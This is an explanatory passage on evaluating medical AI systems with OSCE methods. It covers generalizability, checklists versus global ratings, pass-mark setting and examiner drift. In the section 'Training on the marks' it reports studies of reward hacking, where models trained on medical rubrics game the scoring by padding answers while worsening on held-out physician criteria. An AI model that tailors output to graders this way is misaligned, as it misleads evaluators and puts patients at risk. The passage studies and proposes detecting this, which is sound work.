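Trejo-Mejía and colleagues reported a generalizability coefficient, the reliability figure for ranking candidates, of 0.93 for a final examination in Mexico City, but their own variance components seem to support only 0.63. Each of the 278 students completed 18 six-minute stations. The variance between students was 17.65, and the student-by-station variance, which includes the remaining noise because each student met each station once, was 187.37. Dividing the second figure by 18 stations gives 10.41, and 17.65 / (17.65 + 10.41) is 0.63. This is close to the pooled figure from the meta-analysis and within the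 range of 0.51 to 0.78 found in earlier studies of similar examinations. By the same formula, the examination would need about 43 stations to reach 0.80. Adding four stations would raise the coefficient from 0.63 to 0.67, whereas Trejo-Mejía and colleagues expected a rise from 0.93 to 0.94.

The Korean study seems at first to contradict case specificity. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined a joint OSCE that five medical schools had cut from 12 cases to eight. The 439 students took it over four days, and the generalizability coefficients were between 0.69 and 0.71. Cases accounted for only 0% to 2.03% of the variance. Park and colleagues concluded that schools wanting a more reliable examination should add checklist items to each case instead of adding cases.

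But that percentage is the main effect of cases, which reflects how much the cases differed in average difficulty, not case specificity. If Anna excels at chest pain and Ben at headaches, the two cases can have the same average mark even though the students rank in opposite orders on them. The student-by-case interaction measures case specificity, and it accounted for 1.69% to 2.60% of the variance. Differences between students, which the examination was meant to measure, accounted for only 1.05% to 1.45%. On every day of the examination, the interaction was at least one and a half times as large as the variance between students.

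All these percentages are small because Park and colleagues analysed individual checklist items, where differences between items and leftover noise accounted for well over 90% of the variance. Averaging over about 160 items removes most of that noise, but averaging over eight cases removes much less of the interaction.

With checklist items taking the place of runs in the formula, the study's figures for 12 July give 0.71 for eight cases with about 20 items each, as reported. Doubling the items at each case would raise this to 0.76. Spreading the original number of items over 16 cases, about ten to a case, would give 0.77, and 16 cases with 20 items each would give 0.83. With only eight cases, no number of added items could raise it above 0.82. The evidence therefore supports adding cases, although Park and colleagues had a good practical reason to hesitate, because two more cases would have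 needed 32 more physician examiners and eight more standardized patients.

Cost is the usual obstacle to adding stations. Al Ghaithi put the average at $353 per candidate, with enormous variation. One way to save money is sequential testing, which *Assessing the growth in clinical skills using a progress clinical skills examination* takes from earlier researchers. Everyone takes a short examination, and candidates whose result is in doubt are tested further. An evaluator could do the same with AI systems, saving the more expensive stations for systems close to the pass mark.

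### Whether AI systems show case specificity

AI systems have uneven abilities. Before trying AMIE's video system with actors, Nagda and colleagues tested it on 500 short audio and video clips, each designed to isolate one skill, such as noticing a cough or following a patient's pointing finger. The system responded to each clip four times, and a language model graded the answers. AMIE scored 88% on recognising pain behaviour, such as wincing, but 29% on judging a patient's emotional state, 24% on tremor, and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can be a sign of a brain or inner-ear disorder.

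With scores like these, a short examination could make the system look excellent or hopeless, depending on its stations. The system would do well with a painful shoulder but would probably fail with a dizzy patient whose diagnosis depended on nystagmus. Few actors could produce nystagmus on demand, so a circuit with actors is likely to miss one of the system's worst weaknesses.

This unevenness does not prove case specificity in the technical sense. If every candidate found nystagmus nearly impossible to see over a video link, the low score would reflect a difficult case, like the main effect in the Korean study. Separating difficulty from C requires comparing several candidates on the same cases.

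Nagda and colleagues' comparison of different versions of AMIE suggests that the gap between a fuller and a simpler version depends heavily on the skill being tested. On signs such as a swollen abdomen, the talking part alone scored 33%, and adding the part that records what it sees raised this to 88%. On joint movement, adding the planning part raised the score from 50% to 65%. The fuller version scored higher in all the examples the paper reports.

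Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied generalizability theory to six leading models. Each model took four AI safety tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals, inside different kinds of supporting software. On identical questions about flattery, one of these set-ups lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The overall generalizability coefficient was 0.251, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data are consistent with anything from no dependable ranking to a very good one. The four tests also measure different qualities, so weak agreement between them is less surprising than it would be between clinical cases.

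Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small language model sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across sets. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Variants of one template added little information, because a model that could solve one could usually solve the others. Five variants of Mr Reid's chest pain, differing only in his age and job, would likewise give much less information than five different patients.

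Several questions about one case provide less information than the same number of independent questions, and how much less depends on how alike they are. Qiu found that programming tasks from the same software project were almost independent of one another. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.22 in difficulty between questions about the same business case. The standard correction multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of questions per case and ρ is that correlation. With five questions on each of 20 cases, the multiplier is 1.88, so the 100 questions provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. These calculations apply to the precision of one model's average score, which both shared difficulty and the model's own weaknesses affect.

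However, there is good evidence for reruns. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, with both models in each pair answering the same questions. The noise from a model answering the same question differently each time was usually greater than the noise from the choice of questions. Similar models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the effect of the choice of questions mostly cancels out when their scores are compared. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models that answered each question once had to differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging repeated answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points.

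In the formula, Wang's result corresponds to a small C and a large E. If the earlier illustration had C = 0.20 and E = 0.60, eight stations run once would still give 0.67, but running each five times would give 0.83 instead of 0.71. Reruns would then be well worthwhile, though forty stations run once would still do better, at 0.91.

Wang's evidence comes from questions with right or wrong answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and from models of similar ability. It applies better to comparing two versions of AMIE than to comparing AMIE with doctors, who are likely to find different cases hard. How much the choice of questions matters also depends on the model's settings. On one programming test, it mattered more when Wang's models ran at a low "temperature", a setting that makes their answers less random. Evaluators can check whether an examination needs more stations by running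 every pilot station at least twice with several systems. It does if the systems' ranking changes from station to station but not from run to run.

Stable reruns on their own are therefore weak evidence that a score is dependable. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, ran each model three times and found that scores varied by at most 0.45 percentage points. The paper concludes that the differences between models mainly reflect real differences in clinical reasoning. However, the three runs used the same cases, so they rule out noise between runs but don't show whether the ranking would hold on a new set of cases.

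A related method, item response theory, estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Baig and Violato (2012), in *Temporal stability of objective structured clinical exams*, used it on six stations that a Canadian programme had given to about 200 foreign-trained doctors one year and a different group the next. The stations' difficulty stayed stable, and their ability to separate strong candidates from weak ones changed slightly at only one station. In principle, examiners could use such estimates to compare AI systems fairly even if the systems took different stations.

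*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies item response theory to language models answering medical questions. It also checks that the questions on each topic measure a single ability, which is sensible because strong case specificity would undermine that assumption. The small number of candidates is a larger obstacle. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large groups of people, and an AI OSCE usually has two or three candidates.

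### Comparing two or three systems

Reliability depends on how much the candidates differ, which is hard to estimate from only a few of them. With two systems, the estimate of P comes from a single difference. Adding an obviously weak chatbot to a comparison of two strong systems will also raise P, and with it the reliability figure, without making the strong systems any easier to tell apart.

Even Gringras's six models left an interval covering most of the possible range. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a generalizability study of AI preferences, offers a useful safeguard. It ran the same analysis on artificial data that had as many models as the real study but lacked the effect being studied, which showed how large an effect the method would report when there was none.

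With so few candidates, it makes more sense to estimate the difference between two systems and the uncertainty around it. Both should take the same stations, and the evaluator should subtract one system's mark from the other's at each station. A hard station lowers both marks, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends reporting these paired differences and gives a formula for calculating in advance the smallest difference a test could detect.

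The same components determine the variance of the average difference between two systems, which is 2 × (C/n + E/(n × r)) for n stations each run r times. With the original figures of C = 0.60 and E = 0.20, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.88 for eight stations run once, ±0.78 for eight stations run five times, and ±0.39 for forty stations run once. With P = 0.20, a typical gap between two candidates would be about 0.63. Only the forty-station examination could be expected to detect a gap of that size.

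Nagda and colleagues' intervals narrowed roughly as the formula predicts, by a factor of about 2.2 for five times as many scenarios. In their pilot with 20 scenarios, the 95% interval around AMIE's overall video mark ran from 74.0% to 85.2%, a width of about 11 points. In the main trial with 100 scenarios, it ran from 81% to 86%, a width of about 5 points. This is only approximate evidence for the formula, because a language model marked the pilot and doctors marked the main trial.

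A comparison between an AI system and doctors also depends on how many doctors take part. Ten doctors shared the consultations in that trial, so each saw about ten patients. If the aim is to describe doctors in general, differences between the ten are also a source of error, which researchers can reduce only by recruiting more doctors, not by adding scenarios.

The usual way of calculating a margin of error assumes a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions marked right or wrong, and uses a Bayesian method that models the grouping when several questions share a source. A station marked out of 20 carries more information than one right-or-wrong question, so an OSCE probably needs fewer than a few hundred stations. But twenty checklist marks from one patient are not independent, and an evaluator who counts them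 as twenty separate results will report a margin of error that is much too small.

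## Checklists, global ratings and pass marks

Adding stations makes a score more dependable, but its meaning still depends on how examiners mark each station. They can count what a candidate does or judge the performance as a whole. Medical educators have argued over this choice for thirty years. The choice matters even more when the candidate is software, which can collect some kinds of mark with almost no effort.

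### What each method rewards

With a checklist, the examiner ticks off actions as the candidate performs them, and the mark is the number of ticks, sometimes with extra points for important items. With a global rating, the examiner watches the whole performance and then picks a grade on a short scale. In some examinations the examiner gives one overall grade, and in others a grade for each of several broad skills. Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, used four skills: clinical competence, communication, knowledge and empathy.

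Two hypothetical doctors take the call from Alan Reid, whose "indigestion" is probably a heart attack. Dr Lowe asks 25 questions in a fixed order, including allergies, past operations and travel, and tells him to call an ambulance in the ninth minute. Dr Shah hears that the pain is heavy and began two hours ago on the stairs, asks three more questions, and tells him to call in the second minute. Dr Lowe would score much higher on a long history-taking checklist, but an examiner giving a global rating would almost certainly prefer Dr Shah.

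Mahmoud explains this with a theory of expertise from Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in which beginners gather a great deal of information without much structure, while experts focus on the central problem and skip the rest. Experts can therefore lose marks on a checklist for being efficient. But global ratings are more subjective, depend on the examiner's own knowledge, and are harder for a school to defend if a failed candidate appeals.

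Candidates also adapt to how they are marked. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions, while students who expected global ratings asked more open ones and worked harder on their relationship with the patient. Each group did better on the method it expected.

### Comparisons on human candidates

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, in their first to sixth years of training, at eight 15-minute stations where they operated on bench models. Two surgeons marked each station. One completed a checklist and then a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating. Reliability across stations, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global rating that followed it, and 0.85 for the global rating alone. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the checklist would need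 about 17 stations to reach 0.89.

Regehr and colleagues also found that checklist marks accounted for 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and that adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Filling in a checklist first did not improve a surgeon's global ratings, so their value did not come from the checklist.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) examined validity instead of reliability in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians each interviewed two standardized patients for 15 minutes. The physicians scored highest on the global ratings and lowest on the checklists. Two interviews per person is a small sample, given how much performance varies between cases, but a scoring method that ranks practising doctors below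 medical students is clearly flawed.

In 2015 a team led by Jonathan Ilgen pooled 45 studies that had used both methods in simulations. Their review separates three kinds of reliability, which debates about checklists often run together:

| Reliability between | What it tests | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Whether two examiners agree about one performance | 0.81 | 0.78 |
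| Items | Whether the items on one mark sheet rank candidates alike | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Stations | Whether different stations rank candidates alike | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Two examiners agree about equally well whether they use checklists or global ratings, although checklists are commonly believed to be more objective. The difference between the methods in reliability across items is the least informative, because only four studies measured it for checklists and because an examiner's overall impression can influence every grade on a global rating sheet. The difference in reliability across stations, which is based on ten studies of each method, matters most for a dependable total score. Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.76. But most of the studies tested surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia, so the figures are weaker evidence about conversations with patients.

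Studies of consultations are less favourable to global ratings. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, sent 96 students through eight stations. Examiners marked 39 students with detailed checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station. Reliability between raters and between stations was the same for both. Later, internal medicine residents in their first four years of training took 27 stations. At 13 of them, checklist scores rose with experience as much as rating-scale scores did. Only one station showed the residents' progress on the rating scale but not on the checklist. The reversal that Hodges and colleagues found is therefore a risk with some checklists rather than a general rule.

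*Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods at a final examination in Rwanda. Thirty-six students took 15 stations, and at each one an examiner completed a 20-mark checklist and then chose fail, borderline or pass. Overall scores from the two methods correlated at 0.92. Ibrahim and colleagues report that nobody fell below the pass mark of 64.4% on any checklist, yet examiners gave six fail grades. They conclude that global ratings catch problems that checklists miss. The lack of checklist failures is surprising, though. At one station the average was 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and with that much spread a few of the 36 students would normally score below 64.4%. There was also no independent check that the six fail grades were right.

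Checklist length made no significant difference to how well observers agreed in *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability* (Hurley, Giffin and colleagues, 2015), although longer lists could plausibly overload examiners. In the study, 57 emergency physicians and senior residents watched four scripted stations on video. Each observer marked two stations with 20-item checklists and two with 40-item checklists that included the same 20 core items. A panel of physicians who had replayed the videos decided the correct answers. Observers marked 85.6% of the core items correctly with the short lists and 84.5% with the long ones.

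The extra items did little harm to accuracy, but observers still scored about one core item in seven incorrectly, and about one in four at a station on vertigo. Their errors tended to favor the student. An earlier study cited by Hurley and colleagues found that standardized patients became less accurate with longer lists, so the result may hold only for examiners who don't also have to play the patient.

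### The case for checklists

Checklists are still used despite these comparisons, partly because they show candidates what went wrong. A doctor can learn what to do next time from an empty box beside "asks whether the pain spreads", but learns little from a global rating of 2 out of 5. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013), 45 Danish doctors scanned the same man's heart. Both methods separated beginners, trainees and consultants, and the checklist also gave each doctor separate marks for every image.

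When two experts marked the same ten scans, their agreement was 0.95 for the total checklist score and 0.61 for the global rating. Agreement on the checklist fell to 0.66 when Nielsen and colleagues averaged the marks instead of adding them up. Much of the checklist's advantage probably came from counting how many images the doctor had recorded, which is easy to agree on.

Another argument for checklists is that they can be used by examiners with less expertise. This makes sense for simple facts, since an actor can record whether the candidate asked about smoking, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), six experienced OSCE raters and six newcomers marked videos of 12 students at four stations. The reliability of checklist scores was 0.76 for the experienced raters and only 0.42 for the newcomers.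 For global ratings, it was 0.86 and 0.70 respectively. All the raters completed the checklist first, which may have helped the newcomers give sensible global ratings. Even so, the result does not support giving a checklist to an untrained examiner.

The strongest reason to keep a checklist is that it can include errors that must never happen. Examiners need to word such items very precisely. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* tested checklists of critical decisions, such as recognizing a blocked airway, with eight raters who watched 22 recorded performances. Agreement was 0.30 on whether the decisions were correct and 0.39 on whether they were timely, compared with 0.50 for a single global grade. Discussion afterwards showed that the raters disagreed about which items were relevant. "Tells him to call an ambulance now" leaves much less room for disagreement than "manages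 the emergency appropriately".

### Mixed schemes

Many examinations now combine the methods. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, describes how checklists have changed from lists of yes/no items to ones that concentrate on key features, or "chunk" related actions into a single item, and weight items differently. An examiner could give zero to three marks for persuading Mr Reid to go to hospital, instead of separate ticks for naming the danger, explaining it and checking that he has understood. This gives credit for quality while still showing the candidate which part was weak.

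*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared checklists with five-point global grades for 93 students in Saudi Arabia, at 20 stations over two courses. The two methods shared between 35% and 87% of their variation, depending on the station. Khan and Khan suggest using the checklist to decide who passes at stations where the methods agree poorly, and the global grade to settle borderline cases. But poor agreement doesn't show which method is at fault. If the checklist omits what matters, this rule would base the pass decision on the worse method.

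Mr Reid's mark sheet also combines three methods of marking. When the candidate is an AI, the checklist shows what information the AI gathered, the global rating shows whether the AI used that information sensibly, and the automatic failure catches a dangerous omission.

### Physician-written rubrics for AI

Language models complicate the old argument, because the 25 questions that take Dr Lowe most of a ten-minute station take a chatbot almost no time. If examiners use a long checklist to compare a chatbot with experienced doctors, the doctors may lose marks for the habits that make them experts. A higher score for the chatbot would then be evidence that it is thorough, but only weak evidence that it has better judgement.

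The best-known scoring schemes for medical AI closely resemble checklists. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a model writes a reply to a conversation about health, and a second language model checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion carries points, and undesirable content can lose points. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the original version has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria (Dixit and Hosseini, *Are We Grading Properly?*, 2026). Similar benchmarks cover other professions, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that most still add up weighted checklist items.

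Unlike an OSCE candidate, a model tested on HealthBench doesn't conduct a whole consultation. The 20-point rubrics for AMIE's video calls are closer to an OSCE because they cover everything from the first question to the treatment plan.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but this doesn't guarantee that the scores are sound. *GAPS* (2025) argues that the physicians chose and weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements of whether replies met the criteria and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Case writers can therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing context.

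The wording of a criterion can change a score considerably. Suppose a criterion worth six points asks for "at least one of" three warning signs. A reply that names one sign earns all six points, but would earn only two if each sign were a separate two-point item. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria in HealthBench Professional and had the same grader mark the same replies again. In the affected conversations, average scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and grader. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of" a list raised scores by 18.9 points, because replies could now earn partial credit. Across the whole benchmark, scores changed by only a few points, and the ranking of six models stayed the same. Bundled criteria are therefore a bigger problem when deciding whether a model has passed than when ranking models.

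Rubrics may also leave out important criteria. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models check rubrics for flaws, and a majority judged that the rubrics for 89.1% of conversations lacked a criterion that the user's request called for. The models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, so the figure is rough and physicians would need to confirm it.

### Training on the marks

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, an automated examiner scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of attempts, a model can come to adapt its answers to the scoring method, as McIlroy's students did.

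*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics with summed points raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria, kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria covered matters such as whether the reply clearly stated an emergency referral. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

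Before training the model, the team edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Training on these rewards would therefore encourage the model to list many items rather than choose among them.

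Some evaluations now penalize long answers on HealthBench, but when the team cut the trained model's answers by 42%, its score on the separate criteria did not recover. The score regained about a third of the loss when the team grouped the criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if a reply met every criterion in it. A fuller method added a condition that cancels a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the separate criteria to 36.8 and the ordinary HealthBench score to 35.0, but the model was still well below its untrained level on the criteria it had not trained on.

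In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI separated the effects of bad grading from those of bad rubrics. When a weak model graded the medical answers during training, the share of newly earned credit that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21%, but better grading did not solve the problem. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The survey also reports that 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that a reply could meet by including particular content.

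Both experiments used small models and relied on language models as judges, so they don't show how far leading systems have learned to tailor their answers to rubrics. They do suggest that, as a precaution, some clinicians should grade each consultation without seeing the rubric. If a new version of a system gains checklist marks but its global ratings stay flat or fall, it has probably improved at the checklist rather than at medicine.

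### Setting the pass mark

Someone must set a pass mark before a score of 14 out of 20 can count as a pass or a fail. Medical schools often do this by borderline regression, in which the examiner completes a checklist and separately grades the performance as a whole. After the examination, staff plot every candidate's checklist mark against the grade, draw the best-fitting straight line, and use the mark that the line predicts for a "borderline" grade as the station's pass mark.

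Here are invented results for ten students at one station:

| Global grade | Checklist marks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 (clear fail) | 8 |
| 2 (borderline) | 9, 11 |
| 3 (clear pass) | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| 4 (good) | 14, 16 |
| 5 (excellent) | 18 |

The average grade is 3 and the average mark is 13. The best-fitting line rises by 2.5 marks per grade:

**predicted mark = 5.5 + 2.5 × grade**

The line predicts a score of 10.5 at grade 2, so students need at least 10.5 to pass. The two students with 8 and 9 fail, and the borderline student with 11 passes. All ten students' results determine the line, so the pass mark is steadier than the average of the two borderline students' scores would be. Without those two students, the line would still give a pass mark of about 10.8.

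The method relies on checklist marks and overall quality rising together. In this example the line accounts for 87% of the variation in marks, but the figure was 35% at the worst of Khan and Khan's stations. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, by Pell, Homer and Fuller, treats such disagreement as a sign that a station may have a problem. The method also accepts the examiners' grades as given, though some examiners are harsher than others.

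An evaluation of two strong AI systems has no candidates near the borderline. Suppose one system earns 15 marks and a grade of 4, and the other earns 18 marks and a grade of 5. Extending the line through these two points to the borderline grade gives a pass mark of 9. If the weaker system had earned one more mark, the pass mark would be 12. Adding deliberately poor chatbots would supply low scores, but they may fail in quite different ways from a doctor who is almost good enough.

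Evaluators could instead give the station to human students, calculate the pass mark from their results, and apply it to the AI. This is more sensible, but the line relating students' checklist marks to their global ratings may not fit the AI. A thorough chatbot could collect 16 checklist marks while an examiner rated its handling of the case as borderline. Students with that rating averaged about 10.5 marks, which is the pass mark, so the chatbot would pass by 5.5. Evaluators should therefore check whether the AI's marks lie close to the human line before using the human pass mark.

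The Angoff method sets a pass mark without using candidates' results. In Ibrahim and colleagues' examination, panels of five to seven teachers estimated how likely a barely competent student was to earn each checklist item, and their weighted estimates gave the 64.4% pass mark. A panel could set an AI's pass mark the same way by imagining a barely competent doctor, but its estimates would reflect what people find hard. For example, teachers might give such a doctor a 60% chance of remembering to ask about smoking, though even a poor chatbot asks every time.

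### Averages and minimum standards

With any of these methods, examiners still have to decide how to combine the stations. Averaging lets strong stations make up for weak ones. Suppose an AI system scores 95% at 15 stations and 10% at Mr Reid's, where it books him an appointment for the next day. Its average is 89.7%. A doctor who scores 72% at all 16 stations has a much lower average, but Mr Reid would be far safer with the doctor.

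Requiring a minimum mark at every station would fail the system and pass the doctor, but it would also fail many competent candidates, because the mark from a single station is unreliable. Someone with a 95% chance of passing each station has only a 44% chance of passing all 16. Schools can compromise by requiring a good overall mark and a minimum number of passed stations, such as 11 of 16. This works reasonably well for students, whose weaknesses usually show at several stations, but it would not catch the AI system, which passes 15.

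Some evaluators apply thresholds within a case. *ClinConsensus* gives each case 30 criteria and awards no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten. This prevents a poor reply from earning credit for a few easy criteria, but a reply could meet 29 criteria and still miss the one most critical to the patient's survival.

It makes more sense to apply the strict requirement to dangerous errors than to the whole station mark. A single circuit will still often miss these errors. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of consultations, it has a 72% chance of completing 16 stations without one. The mistakes would lower its long-run average by only about two percentage points, even if it scored zero on every station where it made one. Evaluators therefore need to set a separate limit on the rate of dangerous errors and test systems against it on a varied set of emergencies.

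Clinicians have to choose that limit because regression can't determine it. Examiners have never held individual doctors to such a limit, so a fair comparison would pool many doctors' errors on the same emergencies. A system that makes fewer errors than the pooled doctors may still be unsafe if its errors all fall on one kind of patient, such as people who describe a heart attack as indigestion. Evaluators should therefore count errors separately for each kind of emergency.

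## Examiner stringency and drift, in people and in language models

Borderline regression and any comparison between an AI system and doctors both take the examiners' grades as given. But examiners disagree, and the same consultation with Alan Reid might earn 14 marks from one examiner and 11 from another. Three separate errors can cause this.

Examiner stringency is a steady difference between examiners, for example when one marks every candidate about two points lower than a colleague would. Examiner drift is a change in one examiner's standard over time, such as when they mark generously in the morning and severely by late afternoon. A contrast effect occurs when the previous candidate's performance influences the mark, so that a competent candidate looks weak after a brilliant one.

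Differences in stringency tend to even out if a candidate meets many examiners. Drift and contrast effects depend on the order in which an examiner sees the candidates, so they can favour one group over another if, say, an evaluator schedules all the AI consultations for the afternoon.

### Hawks and doves

Medical educators call severe examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, measured the difference in PLAB 2, which had 18 stations at the time, using data from 442 sittings in which 862 examiners marked 17,604 candidates. Examiners gave each performance a domain score out of 12 and a separate global grade from 0 to 3. They moved between stations from one sitting to the next, which allowed Homer to separate their stringency from station difficulty and candidate ability.

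| Source of variation | Domain scores | Global grades |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Candidate | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Station | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Sitting | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Unexplained | 66.5% | 75.9% |

At a single station, the domain score depended more on the examiner than on the candidate, even though the examiners had trained and had calibrated in pairs that morning. Two examiners picked at random would differ by about one point out of 12 on average. The unexplained variation includes case specificity, which Homer could not isolate because each candidate met each station only once.

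Over all 18 stations, reliability was 0.75 for domain scores and 0.69 for global grades. Examiners' stringency affected global grades only half as much as domain scores, but the grades were less reliable because they contained more unexplained variation. These reliability figures count only relative error, which excludes stringency because a strict examiner lowers everyone's marks in a sitting equally. Counting absolute error, which includes stringency and the difficulty of the stations and the sitting, reduces the figures to 0.68 and 0.64. The lower figures apply if one clinician marks an AI system's consultations and another marks the doctors'.

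Examiners also differ in how widely they spread their marks. One might give 40% to a performance they grade as a fail and 75% to one they grade as good, while another gives 20% and 95%. Both could have the same average, so comparing averages would miss the difference. *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023) found that differences in spread accounted for 7% of the variation in domain scores among performances with the same global grade, compared with 34% for ordinary stringency. Homer then estimated what a typical examiner would have given each candidate. By this estimate, about 5% of results at single stations were passes that should have been fails, and about as many were the reverse. Over the whole examination, these errors fell to 0.4% and 3.3%.

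### Drift and the order of candidates

Hope and Cameron looked for drift in a 13-station examination that 278 third-year students took over two days. The first students to sit a station in a day scored 3.27% higher than the last, according to Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*. Two students who failed would probably have passed if they had been examined in the morning. Marks on a computer-marked online section did not fall over time.

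Marks can fall during a day of exams because later candidates are tired or less able, or rise because early candidates tell later ones what to expect, so a change in marks doesn't prove that the examiners changed. Marking the same filmed performance at different times of day removes these possibilities. If its mark falls, the change must come from the examiner.

In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) used recordings in this way in an examination for 113 third-year students at Keele University. The team filmed a few volunteers at each station in the morning, and examiners marked the films on tablets between live candidates. Half of the examiners saw films A and B early in their session and C and D late, and the other half saw C and D early and A and B late. Each film therefore had both early and late marks,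 so differences in quality between the films cancelled out.

On a scale from 6 to 27, examiners gave the films an average score of 19.9 when they saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late. The difference of 1.3 points is 6.2% of the scale. This is a small effect by the usual convention (d = 0.35), but nearly a quarter of all performances in the examination were close enough to the pass mark for 1.3 points to change the result.

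The evidence for drift is still tentative. When Yeates and colleagues analysed all the marks, live and filmed, they found a decline of only 0.06 points per candidate, which could have been chance. Over eight candidates that would be about half a point, much less than the decline in marks for the filmed performances alone. Examiners also knew which performances were on film, although this seems unlikely to have made them harsher only later.

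The study found no contrast effect. Films scored 19.5 after stronger candidates and 18.9 after weaker ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a contrast effect would have lowered scores after stronger candidates. Earlier experiments with doctors assessing trainees at work had found a moderate effect, which explained more of the variation in marks than stringency did (24% against 18%). Yeates and colleagues suggest that the Keele students may have been too similar to produce the effect. Candidates in an AI trial may differ far more, so a run of fluent, exhaustive chatbot consultations could make the next doctor seem curt.

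Findings from other studies differ on the direction of drift. Yeates and colleagues cite one study in which marks rose by 0.88% per station over a ten-station practice examination, and another, of nurses in Ontario, that found a decline at only one of 12 stations, possibly because of a single examiner. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations*, analysed 2,331 examinations at Cambridge over five years and found no consistent pattern between days. In the final-year examination, the odds of passing a station were twice as high on the second day as on the first in 2010, but half as high in 2012.

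By contrast, *Gaining an advantage by sitting an OSCE after your peers* reports that the odds of passing a station rose by 20% a day over five days, with weaker students benefiting most. Because the study compared different students on different days, it cannot show whether examiners became more lenient or students learned from their friends. The safest assumption is that drift may occur in any examination and that its direction is unpredictable.

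### Language models as examiners of students

An automated examiner typically works from a transcript made by speech-recognition software. It doesn't get tired or remember the previous candidate, provided each transcript goes into a fresh session. How closely its marks match human examiners' marks depends heavily on what it has to judge.

Language models do best on narrow questions. *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment* (Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell if a student had summarized the patient's history, using 2,027 recorded examinations from a medical school in Dallas. GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.88 against the human examiners. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

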